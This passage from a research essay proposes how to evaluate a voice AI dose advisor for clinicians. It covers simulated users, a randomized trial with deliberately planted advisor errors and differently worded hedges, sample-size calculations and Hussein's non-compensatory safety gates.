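The simulated clinician is probably the weakest part, as with LACIE's simulated listener. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) explains that simulated users are attractive because learning by trial and error can take a great many conversations, each of which would otherwise need a real person. But *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on customer-service tasks and found the simulations too cooperative. When the agent made a mistake, the simulated users tended to change course quietly instead of objecting. Agents succeeded more often with them than with people, and more capable models did not necessarily make more realistic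 users.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that an agent's success rate changed by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. The simulations matched speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English least well. An advisor trained with one polite simulator might learn to give warnings that the simulator always follows but a real doctor ignores. Training with several simulators and testing with another would reduce this problem, but only a test with clinicians can show whether the warnings work.

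### A trial with planted errors

Such a test would put clinicians in a simulated emergency with a manikin, an actor playing the parent, and a voice advisor that is sometimes wrong by design. Each clinician would hear one of three versions, assigned at random. In the example below, the advisor has flagged a doubt about the weight.

| Version | Words after the dose |
|---|---|
| No hedge | None |
| Generic disclaimer | "Please use your own clinical judgement." |
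| Specific reason | "I may have misheard the weight." |

The disclaimer and the specific reason for caution are each six words long, so length can't explain a difference in their effects. The disclaimer follows every answer, as it would in a real product. The specific reason follows only answers flagged by the advisor's own signals, which flag some right answers and miss some wrong ones. The test doesn't give the reason after every planted error because no real advisor could detect them all.

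The planted errors should include a misheard weight, a wrong dose per kilo and a missed fact, such as a drug the child already takes. Each needs something in the room that would expose it, such as a wristband, a protocol card or the parent. The researchers should try the errors out first, because if hardly anyone can find an error, the trial can't show whether a hedge helps. Zheng and colleagues dropped factual errors from their main study after a pilot in which six of 21 people noticed a broken requirement and only one noticed a factual error. The instructions shouldn't mention errors, and most of the advice should be right, or the clinicians will be unusually suspicious.

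The researchers could borrow the noise conditions that Ray and Barres used, which include background noise, sudden bursts, dropped audio and muffled speech. They could also borrow the interruptions, which Ray and Barres treated separately. The clinician would also have a second task, such as ventilating the manikin by hand and calling out whenever its oxygen level drops. Performance on that task matters too, because a hedge that makes a doctor stop ventilating does harm.

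The trial would measure four things:

- the share of wrong advice that clinicians follow
- the share of right advice that they reject
- the time from the end of the question to the order for the drug
- whether they remember the caveat

The memory question should come only after the last scenario, because asking it earlier would teach people to listen for caveats. The researchers should also record what the clinician tells the nurse, which would show whether the clinician passes on the caveat.

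Suppose that clinicians follow 50% of wrong advice without a hedge and 35% with a specific reason. The starting figure is plausible, given that the Madrid doctors agreed with 57% of the wrong suggestions they saw. To have an 80% chance of detecting this fall at the usual 5% significance level, the number of wrong-advice encounters in each group must be about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.65) / (0.50 − 0.35)²

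This gives 167, and a slightly more exact formula gives 170. If the researchers want to compare all three pairs of groups at a stricter significance level, they need about 220.

Reducing the share of wrong answers that clinicians follow by 15 points, from 50% to 35%, is ambitious. In the earlier example of a high hedging threshold, the advisor flagged 60% of its wrong answers. If clinicians still followed 50% of the unflagged ones, they would have to follow only 25% of the flagged ones to reach 35% overall (0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 50%).

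The 170 encounters per group would be enough only if each came from a different clinician. One clinician's decisions tend to resemble each other, so repeated encounters add less information. If each clinician meets *m* wrong answers and the correlation between a clinician's decisions is *r*, the researchers must multiply 170 by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With four wrong answers each and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.6. Each group then needs 272 encounters from 68 clinicians, so the whole trial needs 204 clinicians. That is fewer than the 510 needed with one wrong answer each, but clinicians may become warier after the first error they catch.

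### Hussein's safety gates

Even in a successful trial, average results can hide a rare disaster. Suppose an advisor passes 985 of 1,000 simulations, but in three of the 15 failures it recommends 3,000 mg for a small child without confirming the weight. A hospital should refuse to use that advisor despite its 98.5% pass rate.

Hussein proposes safety gates for this problem. Before testing, the evaluators define what the system is for, and clinicians decide which failures are critical. The system then needs separate evidence in six areas:

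- recognising the speech that matters clinically
- preserving what the speaker meant
- fitting local clinical practice
- recognising danger and reaching a human who can help
- giving spoken output that the listener understands and can act on
- governance across all of these

The gates are "non-compensatory", meaning that a good score in one area can't make up for a critical failure in another. Hussein's example is a hypothetical follow-up call in Somali after an operation. If the system misses a warning sign, that failure can block its use even if its average performance is good. Hussein sets no universal numerical thresholds, because these should depend on the task and its risks.

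Hussein calls the scheme an untested conceptual proposal and designed it for patients, so applying it to clinicians extends it beyond its intended use. For a dose advisor, three failures from the opening table would make sensible gates: giving a dose based on a doubtful, unconfirmed weight, adding a false fact to a handover, and failing to announce a correction. A good average can reasonably offset minor faults, such as an extra reason for doubt or a slow sentence.

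Gates also need many simulations, because critical failures should be rare. If an advisor gets through 300 simulations without a critical failure, the true rate could still be almost 1%, so a hospital would have to keep counting these failures after its doctors started using the advisor.
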